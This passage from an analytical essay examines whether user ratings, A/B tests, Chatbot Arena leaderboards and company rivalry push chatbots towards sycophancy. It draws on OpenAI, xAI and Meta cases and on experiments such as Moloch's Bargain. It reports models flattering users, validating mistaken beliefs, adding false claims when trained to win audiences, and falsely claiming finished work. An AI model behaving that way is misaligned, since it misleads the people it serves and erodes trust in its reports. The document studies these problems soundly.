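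Hill and Valentino-DeVries take the opposing view, that OpenAI "turned a dial" which increased usage but put some users at risk. Several facts support them. Return visits were an important measure of success, the company overrode its own specialists, and it went back to a version that its chief executive had described as too sycophantic. By October 2025 it had also set staff a target for more daily users. Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI policy researcher, told the Times that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She was speaking about the general risk of training chatbots to keep people coming back, not about HH. She had studied that risk in 2020, when the companion app Replika used OpenAI's technology.

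Even in the Times article, the dial controls usage, not flattery, and the opening says that the company destabilised some users "inadvertently". Later retellings make stronger claims. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* states that management approved HH "to prioritize engagement metrics". In the Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the metrics decided the choice, but they quote no decision-maker who gave engagement as the reason. OpenAI's explanation was that users had liked the model, which would have led to the same choice.

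How much the decision-makers knew is still in dispute. According to OpenAI, the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both statements could be true if the team's discussion never became part of the formal test results. If the people who approved HH had read the channel, they knowingly risked releasing a model that flattered users. If they had heard only that the model felt "slightly off", they dismissed a vague warning because the numbers favoured release.

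On the evidence so far, OpenAI was trying to increase approval and return visits, and it got flattery because flattery increases both. It knew of the general risk but had not measured it. This is close to what we would expect from the argument from selection, since a company with a sincere policy against sycophancy still picked the sycophantic version. But the people who made the final decision had been warned and had the authority to act on the warning. If Model Behavior had been able to veto updates, HH would not have reached the public, whatever users in the A/B test had preferred. That supports the commercial explanation's claim that companies can change the outcome, at least for a single launch.

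Daniel Paleka's view that product tests have so far played no major role in shaping models is partly right here, because training produced HH's flattery before any A/B test took place. But the company then used the test to choose HH from several candidates, and gave the result more weight than the objection that might have stopped the launch.

### Whether sycophancy tests now block launches

In its post of 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, based even on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, and even when A/B tests looked good. If the company had followed that rule in April, it probably would not have shipped HH. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and offer some users an optional early trial.

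Some of the other promised remedies still depended on approval. In its first post, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction and let people choose among several default personalities. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy for benefit than a thumbs-up, but someone can remain satisfied for months with advice that harms them. A choice of personalities lets users avoid flattery, but those who want it can keep it.

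By August 2025 the company had acted on part of this. OpenAI says it scored the sycophancy of answers to realistic conversations and used the scores as a reward signal in training GPT-5. On a fixed set of test prompts, where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. OpenAI also measured sycophancy during early A/B tests, which it had not done for HH, and found it 69% lower than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% lower among paying users. These results show that the company could lower sycophancy once it chose to measure it, but the sycophancy section of the GPT-5 system card does not give a score that a model must reach before release.

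Training against a sycophancy score also creates a new proxy. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that reducing blatant flattery is a large short-term improvement, but he worries that a model trained this way learns to flatter in ways people do not notice. The A/B figures partly address this concern because they come from real conversations rather than the fixed test, but they would not show subtle flattery if they relied on a grader that could not recognise it.

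GPT-5 uses a router to decide which underlying model answers each message. OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals that include which responses users prefer, when they switch models, and measured correctness. User approval can therefore affect which model people hear from after launch, without any new release for a launch review to examine.

More recent evidence shows that OpenAI uses blocking tests, but does not show that they cover sycophancy. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI introduced alignment evaluations that the model had to pass before most staff could use it as a coding agent. The alignment results in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover such matters as whether the model respects restrictions and whether it misreports its own work. OpenAI's shorter *Safety overview* (2026) mentions the blocking evaluations but not sycophancy. OpenAI does test for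 emotional reliance, a related problem. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* announced a new set of test conversations for this in October 2025. For Astra, OpenAI used simulated users in long conversations and reported an improvement over the previous model.

Anthropic investigated sycophancy as part of its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.5. In July 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 5's results on safeguards, including users' wellbeing, were comparable with the previous model's. Publishing such assessments makes it easier for outsiders to notice a decline, but it is a weaker commitment than a rule that a bad enough score will stop a release.

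xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, provides a case in which a sycophancy score got worse and the launch went ahead. It used a test in which a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer, for example that the remaining element in sodium bicarbonate is nitrogen. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the rate of sycophantic answers is 0.07 for Grok 4, 0.19 for Grok 4.1 when it reasons before answering, and 0.23 when it answers directly. The company trained Grok 4.1 to be less sycophantic and reports that the training helped, yet the new model still gave in about three times as often as the old one. The card states no rate at which xAI would withhold a model.

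Before the launch, xAI spent two weeks giving early builds of Grok 4.1 to a growing share of its users without announcing it. In blind comparisons on live traffic, users preferred the new model 64.78% of the time, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025). They may have liked its style or more perceptive replies rather than its agreement with them, since xAI had set out to improve its personality and helpfulness, and the sycophancy test covers only mistaken factual suggestions. But unlike OpenAI in April, xAI had a sycophancy score for its new model, and it released the version users preferred.

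## How rivalry between companies adds to the pressure

When a company decides how agreeable to make a model, it also has to consider what its rivals offer. Public leaderboards rank competing models by popular vote, and a low rank can reduce the attention a company gets from the press and customers. Users who dislike a change can also leave for another chatbot. Either threat could lead a company to make its model more flattering, even if its staff would rather not.

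### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, is the best-known leaderboard of this kind. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The organisers, first called LMSYS and then LMArena, now use the name Arena. They have hosted more than 300 tests of unreleased models and claim that each vote "has shaped real-world AI performance and development".

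Simply counting wins would be unfair to models that happened to face strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that people also use to rank players in sports and online games. It finds the set of scores that best accounts for all the votes. On Arena's scale, the chance that one model beats another is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the first model's score minus the second's. Equal scores give each model a 50% chance. A lead of 50 points raises the chance to 57%, and a lead of 100 points raises it to 64%. Because most models share some opponents, Arena can rank two models that have never met.

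A vote records one person's approval of one answer. Voters do not have to check whether the answer is correct, and they may never act on it. In this respect a vote is closer to a thumbs-up than to a judgement about whether the model was good for someone over time.

### Picking the variant that wins votes

Arena lets companies test unreleased models under code names. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) spent January to March 2025 repeatedly asking the site's anonymous models who had trained them. From the answers, they identified 27 variants from Meta and ten from Google on the main leaderboard. These counts are estimates, because models can be wrong about their own origins. Arena publishes a score only for a model that the company goes on to release. According to the paper's conference abstract, the company with 27 variants then released a model that took second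 place.

A company can therefore test many variants and release the one that voters like most, as in choosing the best of ten candidates in the earlier worked example. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect on a company's score but give two different figures. In their summary of findings, testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but in the main text and appendix, testing 20 variants raises it by about 50.

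The gain depends on how much the variants differ. In the worked example, the best of ten lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points implies a standard deviation of 65 points. The best of 20 lies 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points implies only 27. Arena objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said even this disappears as new votes come in.

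The two sides are partly describing different situations. If all 50 variants were identical, the winner would have won by luck, and new votes would bring its score back down. Singh and colleagues calculate a gain of about 18 points in this case, which is not far from Arena's 11. If voters prefer some variants to others, with a standard deviation of 20 points, they calculate a gain of about 56. Most of that gain would remain after new votes, because the winning variant really is better at winning votes.

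Singh and colleagues also tried the method on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena answered that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that is allowed to choose which result to publish can still benefit from noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them.

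Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product. Arena also denies that it favoured large companies. It says that any developer may test as many variants as its system can handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025.

The argument about sycophancy depends little on whether the published scores are inflated. Arena says that a large gain in score can come only from substantial improvements to the model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best one. LMArena likewise calls it "a positive thing" when testing helps models optimise for millions of people's preferences. The best model by this measure is the one voters choose most often. If voters give some weight to flattery, a company that picks the winner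 will tend to pick a more flattering model, even if every score is exact. Publishing all the scores would make the contest fairer, but it would not change what voters like.

Leaderboard results can also affect which version a company ships. Singh and colleagues describe developers who finish training with several candidates of similar overall quality, each better at different tasks. They say that a clear lead on a leaderboard can then tip the decision. As in the worked example, flattery has the most influence when the candidates are this closely matched.

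Meta's variants differed in manner. Singh and colleagues asked each one who it was, sometimes telling it to give only its name and its maker. Most answered in a few words, such as "Llama, trained by Meta." One, code-named spider, gave long explanations, beginning one with "Very direct and refreshing!" and another with "A refreshingly direct question!" These replies are anecdotes, and Singh and colleagues do not identify spider as the variant that Meta later entered publicly. But the replies show that the candidates voters were judging included a model that complimented people for asking its name.

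Votes can also shape models through training. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model with 7 billion parameters, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site, the copies beat a fixed opponent 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data did not make the model more knowledgeable. Arena pointed out that a language model rather than human voters judged the ArenaHard answers. Developers can therefore train for this kind of contest, but the experiment did not measure how many real votes they would gain.

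### The Llama 4 variant

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, and promoted it with a high Arena score. The score belonged to a different version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the customized model's contests and added the downloadable version to the site, where it ranked 32nd, according to TechCrunch.

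The gap between second place and 32nd suggests that a company can gain a lot by tuning a model for voters. It does not show how much of the gain came from flattery, because the two versions' answers also differed in length, formatting and chattiness. The episode is also an unusual example of market selection, because votes influenced the model's publicity more than the product. Meta advertised the model with the version tuned for voters but gave developers the plainer one.

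Arena responded by tightening its rules. It had defended its earlier policy by saying that it published only the score of the model a company released. Willison argued that this missed the main problem, because a company can test dozens of models and then release whichever scored highest. Requiring the tested model to match the released one stops a company from advertising one model and shipping another, but it also means that a company that wants a high rank has to ship the version that pleases voters.

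### What the leaderboard corrects for

Arena's organisers have known for some time that voters respond to presentation. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) examined why GPT-4o mini, a small model, ranked so high and why Anthropic's Claude ranked lower than many people's experience suggested it should. The ranking changed when the organisers adjusted for length and formatting.

The correction, called style control, adds features of the answers to the statistical model. Arena explains that length gets its own score, as if it were another competitor, as do the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. If voters tend to choose the longer answer whichever model wrote it, the calculation attributes those wins to length rather than to the model. The result is an estimate of how the models would compare if their answers were similar in length and formatting.

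In 2025 the organisers extended the method to tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* observed that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones, and added the number of emojis and a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. This comes closer to measuring flattery, but it does not measure whether a model agrees with the user when it should not, because an answer in any tone can correct or endorse a mistake. Measuring unwarranted agreement would require someone to judge whether each user was right.

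Style control also changes only the ranking, not the votes, so a developer who trains on the votes can still teach a model to write whatever voters like. Arena has kept using style control anyway. On the website Hugging Face, andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that a Google model Arena had ranked in May 2026 was missing from the style-controlled data, and an Arena account replied that it had added the model.

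According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, developers may still test several variants before a launch and receive the results privately. Arena also shares conversation data with them to help improve their models. If a company releases a model after such a test, its score is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes remove the luck from a winning score, but the company still benefits from having picked the variant that voters prefer.

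Arena continues to find biases in its votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records two that it corrected in May 2026, both in contests that began partway through an ordinary conversation. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. The second bias suggests that people vote partly for what they are used to.

Arena has also started to rank models on evidence other than votes. In June 2026 it launched a leaderboard for agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, which uses signals such as whether users express disapproval or download the files an agent makes. In October it added an Alignment Index, which covers unauthorised actions, false attribution and false claims to have finished work. An agent that falsely reports success may please a user for a while, so an index that penalises this gives companies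 a reason to avoid one way of winning approval. Arena's list of failures does not include unwarranted agreement in conversation.

### Keeping users after GPT-5

The reaction to GPT-5 gives some idea of what can happen when a company makes its chatbot less flattering. In August 2025, OpenAI released the model, which its own tests had found much less sycophantic than GPT-4o, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users called the new model cold and, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, felt as if they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. About a week after the launch, it made GPT-5 warmer, with small touches such as "Good question", and said that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy.

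Users complained about losing a familiar product without warning as well as about the new model's tone, and not everyone disliked the new model. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard on which people also compare answers side by side, with corrections for length, formatting and loading time. GPT-5 Chat, the conversational version of the model, ranked first on 20 September 2025. OpenAI had made GPT-5 warmer by then, which may have helped. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people will always choose the more flattering chatbot. Those who protested in August may have been a devoted minority, or people may want something different from a long-term companion than from a single answer.

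In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT at OpenAI, declared a "code orange". Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he had described the competitive pressure as the greatest the company had seen and said that the safer model was not connecting with users. One goal was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In November OpenAI released GPT-5.1, which it described as "warmer by default and more conversational", with a wider choice of preset personalities. It added the separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm in December.

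That month Sam Altman declared a "code red" after Google released its well-received Gemini 3. The Wall Street Journal reported that his memo told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Such signals include the one-click ratings that OpenAI had partly blamed for the flattering GPT-4o update in April. Altman reportedly also wanted OpenAI's models back at the top of Arena's leaderboard. If so, he was putting both kinds of pressure on staff, to win more votes from the public and more approval from existing users.

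OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that feedback from people who liked GPT-4o's warmth had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI thus retired the model but kept what its admirers valued, and a small group of loyal users influenced the models that everyone else received.

In less than three weeks in September 2026, Arena added OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon to its text leaderboard, which ranks models by user votes. When competing models appear this quickly, a company that falls behind has little time to wait for users to get used to a franker model.

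OpenAI's decisions after August show a company responding to competitive pressure, but they do not show that rivalry caused a measured rise in sycophancy. OpenAI reported no such rise after its August change, though outsiders could not check its internal tests. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that warmth and unwarranted agreement can increase together in training, but a company that measures both may be able to raise one without the other. The effect of rivals is also hard to separate from that of users, because OpenAI might have restored GPT-4o to stop the complaints even if it had no competitors. The code orange is better evidence of rivalry, because Turley named competition as a reason for acting.

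### An experiment with simulated audiences

The history of one company cannot isolate the effect of competing for approval, so researchers have tried to create that effect in the laboratory. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over an audience and then checked whether the models had become less honest. The title refers to an essay about competitions in which everyone gives up something valuable to keep up with the others.

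The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods from Amazon, campaign statements for US congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each task, El and Zou used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. They prompted the models to stay truthful and keep to the source material. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 characters, each with a short biography. Each character read two messages about the same item, wrote down its thoughts and chose one of the messages.

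El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in two ways. In the first, rejection fine-tuning, they had a model write two messages, kept the one that most of the audience preferred, and trained the model to write more like it. The second, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each member of the audience had thought of the messages, which gave it practice at working out why a message won.

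They then had simulated audiences compare the trained models' messages with those of the untrained models. A separate model, GPT-4o, checked each message for false or harmful content. With text feedback, the results for false content were:

| Task | Model | Wins against untrained model | False content before training | False content after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
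| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts. With these measures included, harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons across both training methods. The two exceptions were the Llama models' social media posts, which became both more popular and more accurate.

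The study's best-known figures exaggerate how closely success and harm were linked. In the abstract, El and Zou pair a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. They also pair Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation. The social media figures are properly paired. Qwen's posts gained 7.5 points, and disinformation in them rose by 188.6%.

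The relative increases also don't show how rare some of the problems were. Llama's share of deceptive sales pitches rose 14%, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches among 1,024 products. The change in Qwen's social media posts is much harder to dismiss, because the number containing disinformation rose from about 17 to about 49.

In sales, training with the first method barely changed Qwen's success rate, which was 50.1% of contests, but raised its rate of misrepresentation from 0.91% to 1.43%. The added dishonesty therefore came with almost no gain in wins. Some of the harm may have come from the training itself rather than the audience's preferences. El and Zou compared the trained models with the untrained ones and with each other. Training another model on randomly chosen messages would help to separate the two causes.

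To test whether the gains depended on simulated people, the researchers asked human participants to compare product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training with text feedback. Participants chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost the same result as with the simulated audience. This supports the claim that a model can learn from simulated customers how to persuade real ones, though only for sales and only for one model.

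The harm varied more between experiments than the gains did. El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described by details such as age, education and income instead of biographies. Populism and misrepresentation again increased, by averages of 19.3% and 18.0%. But disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 5.7%. Whether competition makes a model worse therefore seems to depend on the audience and the kind of harm.

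The experiment also differs from the market for chatbots. The models wrote persuasive text on behalf of sellers, candidates and people posting online, and the readers were not their users. The experiment did not measure whether a model agreed with someone who was wrong. A sales pitch that claims a smartwatch case is silicone, when the product description does not mention silicone, misleads a stranger for a client's benefit, unlike sycophancy, where the person misled is the one the chatbot is supposed to help. Companies also did not compete during training, because the same model wrote both messages in each contest.

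The simulated readers also had no way to find out that a message was false. El and Zou note that real people can draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims, which might reduce the harm. Each reader made a single choice with no later consequences, so a false claim never led to a returned product, a bad review or a lost customer. Chatbot companies depend on people coming back, and some of those people will discover that the chatbot was wrong.

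## Whether users reward agreement and models have grown more agreeable

El and Zou used simulated readers, but the argument from selection depends on how real people behave. Its second premise is that evaluators approve of more agreement than is good for them. If that is false, ratings, votes and retention figures will not favour flattery, however closely companies follow them.

### Early evidence from preference data

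Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic provided some of the earliest evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024). They examined 15,000 pairs of chatbot answers for which a person had already picked the answer they found more helpful. They used GPT-4 to label each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, friendlier or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices when the others were equal.

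Raters were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs, and this match was consistently among the best predictors of their choices. The effect was modest, as no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers, so their choices would push a model towards sycophancy mainly on questions where agreement and truth conflict.

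Sharma and colleagues then tested what happens when a developer optimises for such preferences, using the scoring model from Claude 2's training. When they kept the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less likely to accept a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake. But during reinforcement learning, the model repeated users' mistakes more often and increasingly adjusted its feedback to whether the user liked a piece of writing. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so that stage cannot be the only source of its sycophancy.

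The researchers also asked crowd-workers to choose between a persuasive answer that endorsed a misconception and one that explained the error. The workers usually chose the correction, but less often when the error was harder to spot. Because they did not hold the misconceptions themselves, the test measured whether false answers could fool them rather than whether they liked being agreed with.

### Agreement compared with criticism

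In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how people react when AI models agree with them about their own conduct. They first surveyed 11 leading models and found that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans".

That could mean a relative increase, from 39% of replies to 58%, or a gap of 49 percentage points, from 39% to 88%. The preprint of the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), lists counts for each model that show the second reading is correct. On general requests for advice, human replies that took a clear position endorsed what the user had done 39.1% of the time, while the models averaged 87.4%. That is a gap of about 48 percentage points, and the models endorsed users 2.2 times as often as people did.

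The figure of 49 is probably an average over three sets of prompts. The gap was 48 points for general advice and 51 for Reddit posts. The researchers chose posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong, so the human rate for those posts is zero by design. For statements about harmful actions, they report only the models' rate, which was 47%.

These percentages exclude replies that took no clear position, which made up 57% to 86% of each model's answers and 68% of the human ones. Counting every reply, the models explicitly endorsed the user about twice as often as people did, but the gap shrinks to 13 points (about 25% against 12%). The difference in disapproval was larger, at 19% of human replies and about 3% of the models'. The human replies came from popular Reddit comments and professional advice columns, whose writers may be blunter than a friend.

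Three experiments with 2,405 participants examined how people respond to agreement. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply saying they were either right or wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who had talked to an agreeing chatbot rated its answers 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. They also rated themselves 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions (0.61 points on a seven-point scale). But they were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends.

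This is the pattern that premise 2 predicts, but the experiment compared two extremes. Cheng and colleagues told one GPT-4o chatbot to regard the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and another to regard them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both were polite, but neither weighed the two sides. The researchers included no neutral condition because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Participants clearly preferred the chatbot that took their side to the one that took the other side, but they might not have preferred it to a balanced one.

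The live chats also measured agreeableness more than sycophancy. In the imagined disputes, Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, so agreement was arguably unwarranted. For the live chats, the researchers sought conflicts in which either side might have a reasonable case, so some participants who felt more justified afterwards may have been right.

Users' intention to return is weaker evidence than actual return visits that they reward agreement. In OpenAI's A/B test, users did return more often with HH, a flattering update, but HH may have differed from the other candidates in ways besides flattery.

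*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that people considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. Participants also rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use them again, according to a summary in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026).

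Rathje and colleagues found that people's enjoyment came from being validated, while the change in their attitudes came from a one-sided presentation of facts. A chatbot might therefore keep most of what people enjoy while giving them both sides of the evidence. In that case, selection for enjoyment would make advice more one-sided only if validation and one-sidedness tended to change together in training.

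An experiment by Batista and Griffiths shows how agreement can hold people back. They asked 557 participants to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 over three rounds with a chatbot, which supplied further sequences. The rule was that all three numbers were even. When the chatbot supplied random even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. Only 5.9% found it with an ordinary version of GPT-5.1, about the same as the 8.4% who found it with a chatbot told to supply sequences that fitted the participant's guess.

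The experiment also happened to produce some evidence about retention. Of the participants who received random sequences, 16.1% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who received confirming ones. People seem to have dropped out most often when the chatbot helped them most, as we would expect from premise 2. But they may have found the random numbers confusing, and the share who gave a final guess did not differ significantly between versions.

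### More agreement than usual

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann asked whether people want more sycophancy than chatbots already provide. About 1,500 people each completed ten of 30 decision tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, investing savings, estimating a tax bill or judging a public policy. For each task, participants first said which way they were leaning, then were randomly assigned to decide alone, talk to an ordinary chatbot, or talk to one with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. Everyone experienced all three conditions, and the chats lasted up to four minutes.

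The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. On average, 62% of the points it raised supported the participant's leaning, and the extra instruction increased this to 77%. After each chat, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it was and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task. The researchers acted on one of these choices for 1% of participants, which gave people some reason to answer honestly.

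The experiment also varied the underlying model, so it is possible to compare the effect of extra sycophancy with the effect of a newer model:

| Measure | Effect of more sycophancy | Effect of GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 5) | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Choosing the same chatbot again | −1.5 percentage points | +5.3 percentage points |

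People chose the same chatbot again about 65% of the time. With extra sycophancy, the rate fell by 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. But the margin of error runs from about −3.1 to +0.1 points, so any increase is likely to be tiny. The newer model raised the rate by roughly three times as much as it fell with the extra sycophancy. In these tasks, a company seeking more approval would have done better to improve its model than to make it more flattering.

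Premise 2 also requires approval and benefit to diverge, and there was little sign of that here. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations compared with deciding alone. The more sycophantic version seems to have reduced them by less, although the difference was not always statistically significant. It made people more certain of their answers, but they rated it less useful.

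Conlon and Schwardmann mainly asked whether sycophancy drives people further apart. They compared the final decisions of people who had initially leaned in opposite directions, and found that the ordinary chatbot brought the two groups closer together by about 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had expected the opposite. With the more sycophantic chatbot, this effect almost disappeared. Sycophancy did influence decisions, but at its usual level it had less effect than the information the chatbot provided.

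Flattery may have been less appealing in the experiment than it is elsewhere, because many of the tasks paid people for good decisions and few affected how people saw themselves. Deciding how much of three dollars to give a stranger does not threaten someone's self-image the way a quarrel with a sibling can. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects on choices that involve a person's identity or ego. Their participants were less likely to want a chatbot's help with moral tasks and more likely to want it with complex ones.

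### How both results can hold

Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same conversations as their agreeing chatbot, and both models endorsed users about as often as it did. Conlon and Schwardmann found that their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model on the market. Today's usual level of agreement was therefore the high setting in Cheng and colleagues' experiment and the low setting in Conlon and Schwardmann's. People much preferred it to open disapproval in the first experiment and slightly preferred it to extra encouragement in the second.

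Both preferences are consistent with the earlier model, in which approval peaks at some level of agreeableness, if that peak is near the current level. Approval hardly changes close to a peak, which would explain why extra encouragement made so little difference. Neither experiment tested the most informative case, a chatbot slightly franker than those already on the market. If people like such a chatbot less, their approval helps to keep models as agreeable as they are; otherwise, something else must explain the current level.

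Another possibility is that people want different things in different situations. Someone estimating a tax bill wants the right number, whereas someone who has quarrelled with a partner may want an ally. Approval would then have no single peak, and extra agreement might still win approval in personal conversations even though it slightly reduced approval in the economic tasks. Testing both experiments' chatbots on both kinds of question would help to separate these explanations.

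People may also react differently to flattery they notice. In an experiment reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, participants rated a highly sycophantic chatbot 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than a restrained one. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Many users found compliments at the start of an answer irritating, and some wrote instructions to prevent them. Others, especially people who were isolated or dealing with trauma, wanted affirmation.

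Agreement is harder to notice when it takes the form of a one-sided argument. When Cheng and colleagues' participants wrote about their chatbots, 7% of those with an agreeing chatbot described it as objective or unbiased, almost the same as the 8% of those with a critical one. In an experiment that Conlon and Schwardmann cite, Sun and Wang found that agreement without flattery increased trust. Users might therefore punish obvious compliments while rewarding less obvious agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann's extra instruction increased both compliments and agreement, so their results don't show the effect of each separately. If users react this way, selection could produce models that praise people less but agree with them just as much.

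The experiments also gave each person only a single session, so they could not show whether people tire of praise over months of use, or come to rely on it and find other advisers harsh by comparison.

### What each result predicts

Cheng and colleagues' results, read alone, might suggest that people always reward more agreement, in which case models would keep growing more sycophantic. If approval instead peaks at some level of agreement, agreeableness should level off, and the stable level would be too high only if a franker chatbot served users better. One would in Batista and Griffiths' number task, where people learned far more from examples that did not simply fit their guesses.

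A large company can detect very small preferences, so even weak selection near a peak might matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the repeat-choice rate from 65% to 63.5%, at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 16,000 people per version. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, so a trial of that size would be easy to run.

If making a chatbot slightly less agreeable changes approval as little as making it slightly more agreeable seems to, a company could make its chatbot somewhat franker without losing much approval. Companies would then have more freedom than the argument from selection implies, although a company might still choose the more agreeable version because it clearly won the company's trial.

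### Whether models have become more agreeable

To look for a trend over time, Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same 60 opening messages, one for each leaning in each of the 30 tasks, to 54 other models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Every model gave more points in favour of the user's leaning than against it. The first few models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones. Sycophancy has risen slightly since 2024, but this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.136). Separate measures of agreement and flattery showed no significant trend either. Even if the rise is real, at that rate models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the experiment's more sycophantic chatbot.

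These results are evidence against runaway sycophancy. If user approval peaks at a certain level of sycophancy, models would become more sycophantic at first and then plateau. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have matched their models to the level users prefer. But the plateau could have other causes. For example, companies might train on similar data, or their efforts to reduce sycophancy might roughly cancel out the pressure to increase it.

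The survey could also have missed some changes. It used only each model's first reply, so it could not detect whether a model gives in when a user argues back, or whether it becomes more flattering over a long conversation. In 24% of cases, the grader found no points on either side, and the researchers counted these as evenly balanced. This pulls every model's score towards the middle and may hide differences between models. The paper dates from May 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

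In *The Age of AI Flattery*, Rozado reports an upward trend in flattery, based on an informal test. He simulated 2,400 conversations in which a user challenged a model's first answer, and another model judged whether the reply contained flattery. The rate ranged from about 10% for some models to more than 50% for others. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 flattered users more often than the older GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is weak evidence of a general trend, because the comparison names only a few models, all now old, and relies on a single model as judge. Still, sycophancy might have risen in replies to such challenges while staying level in first replies.

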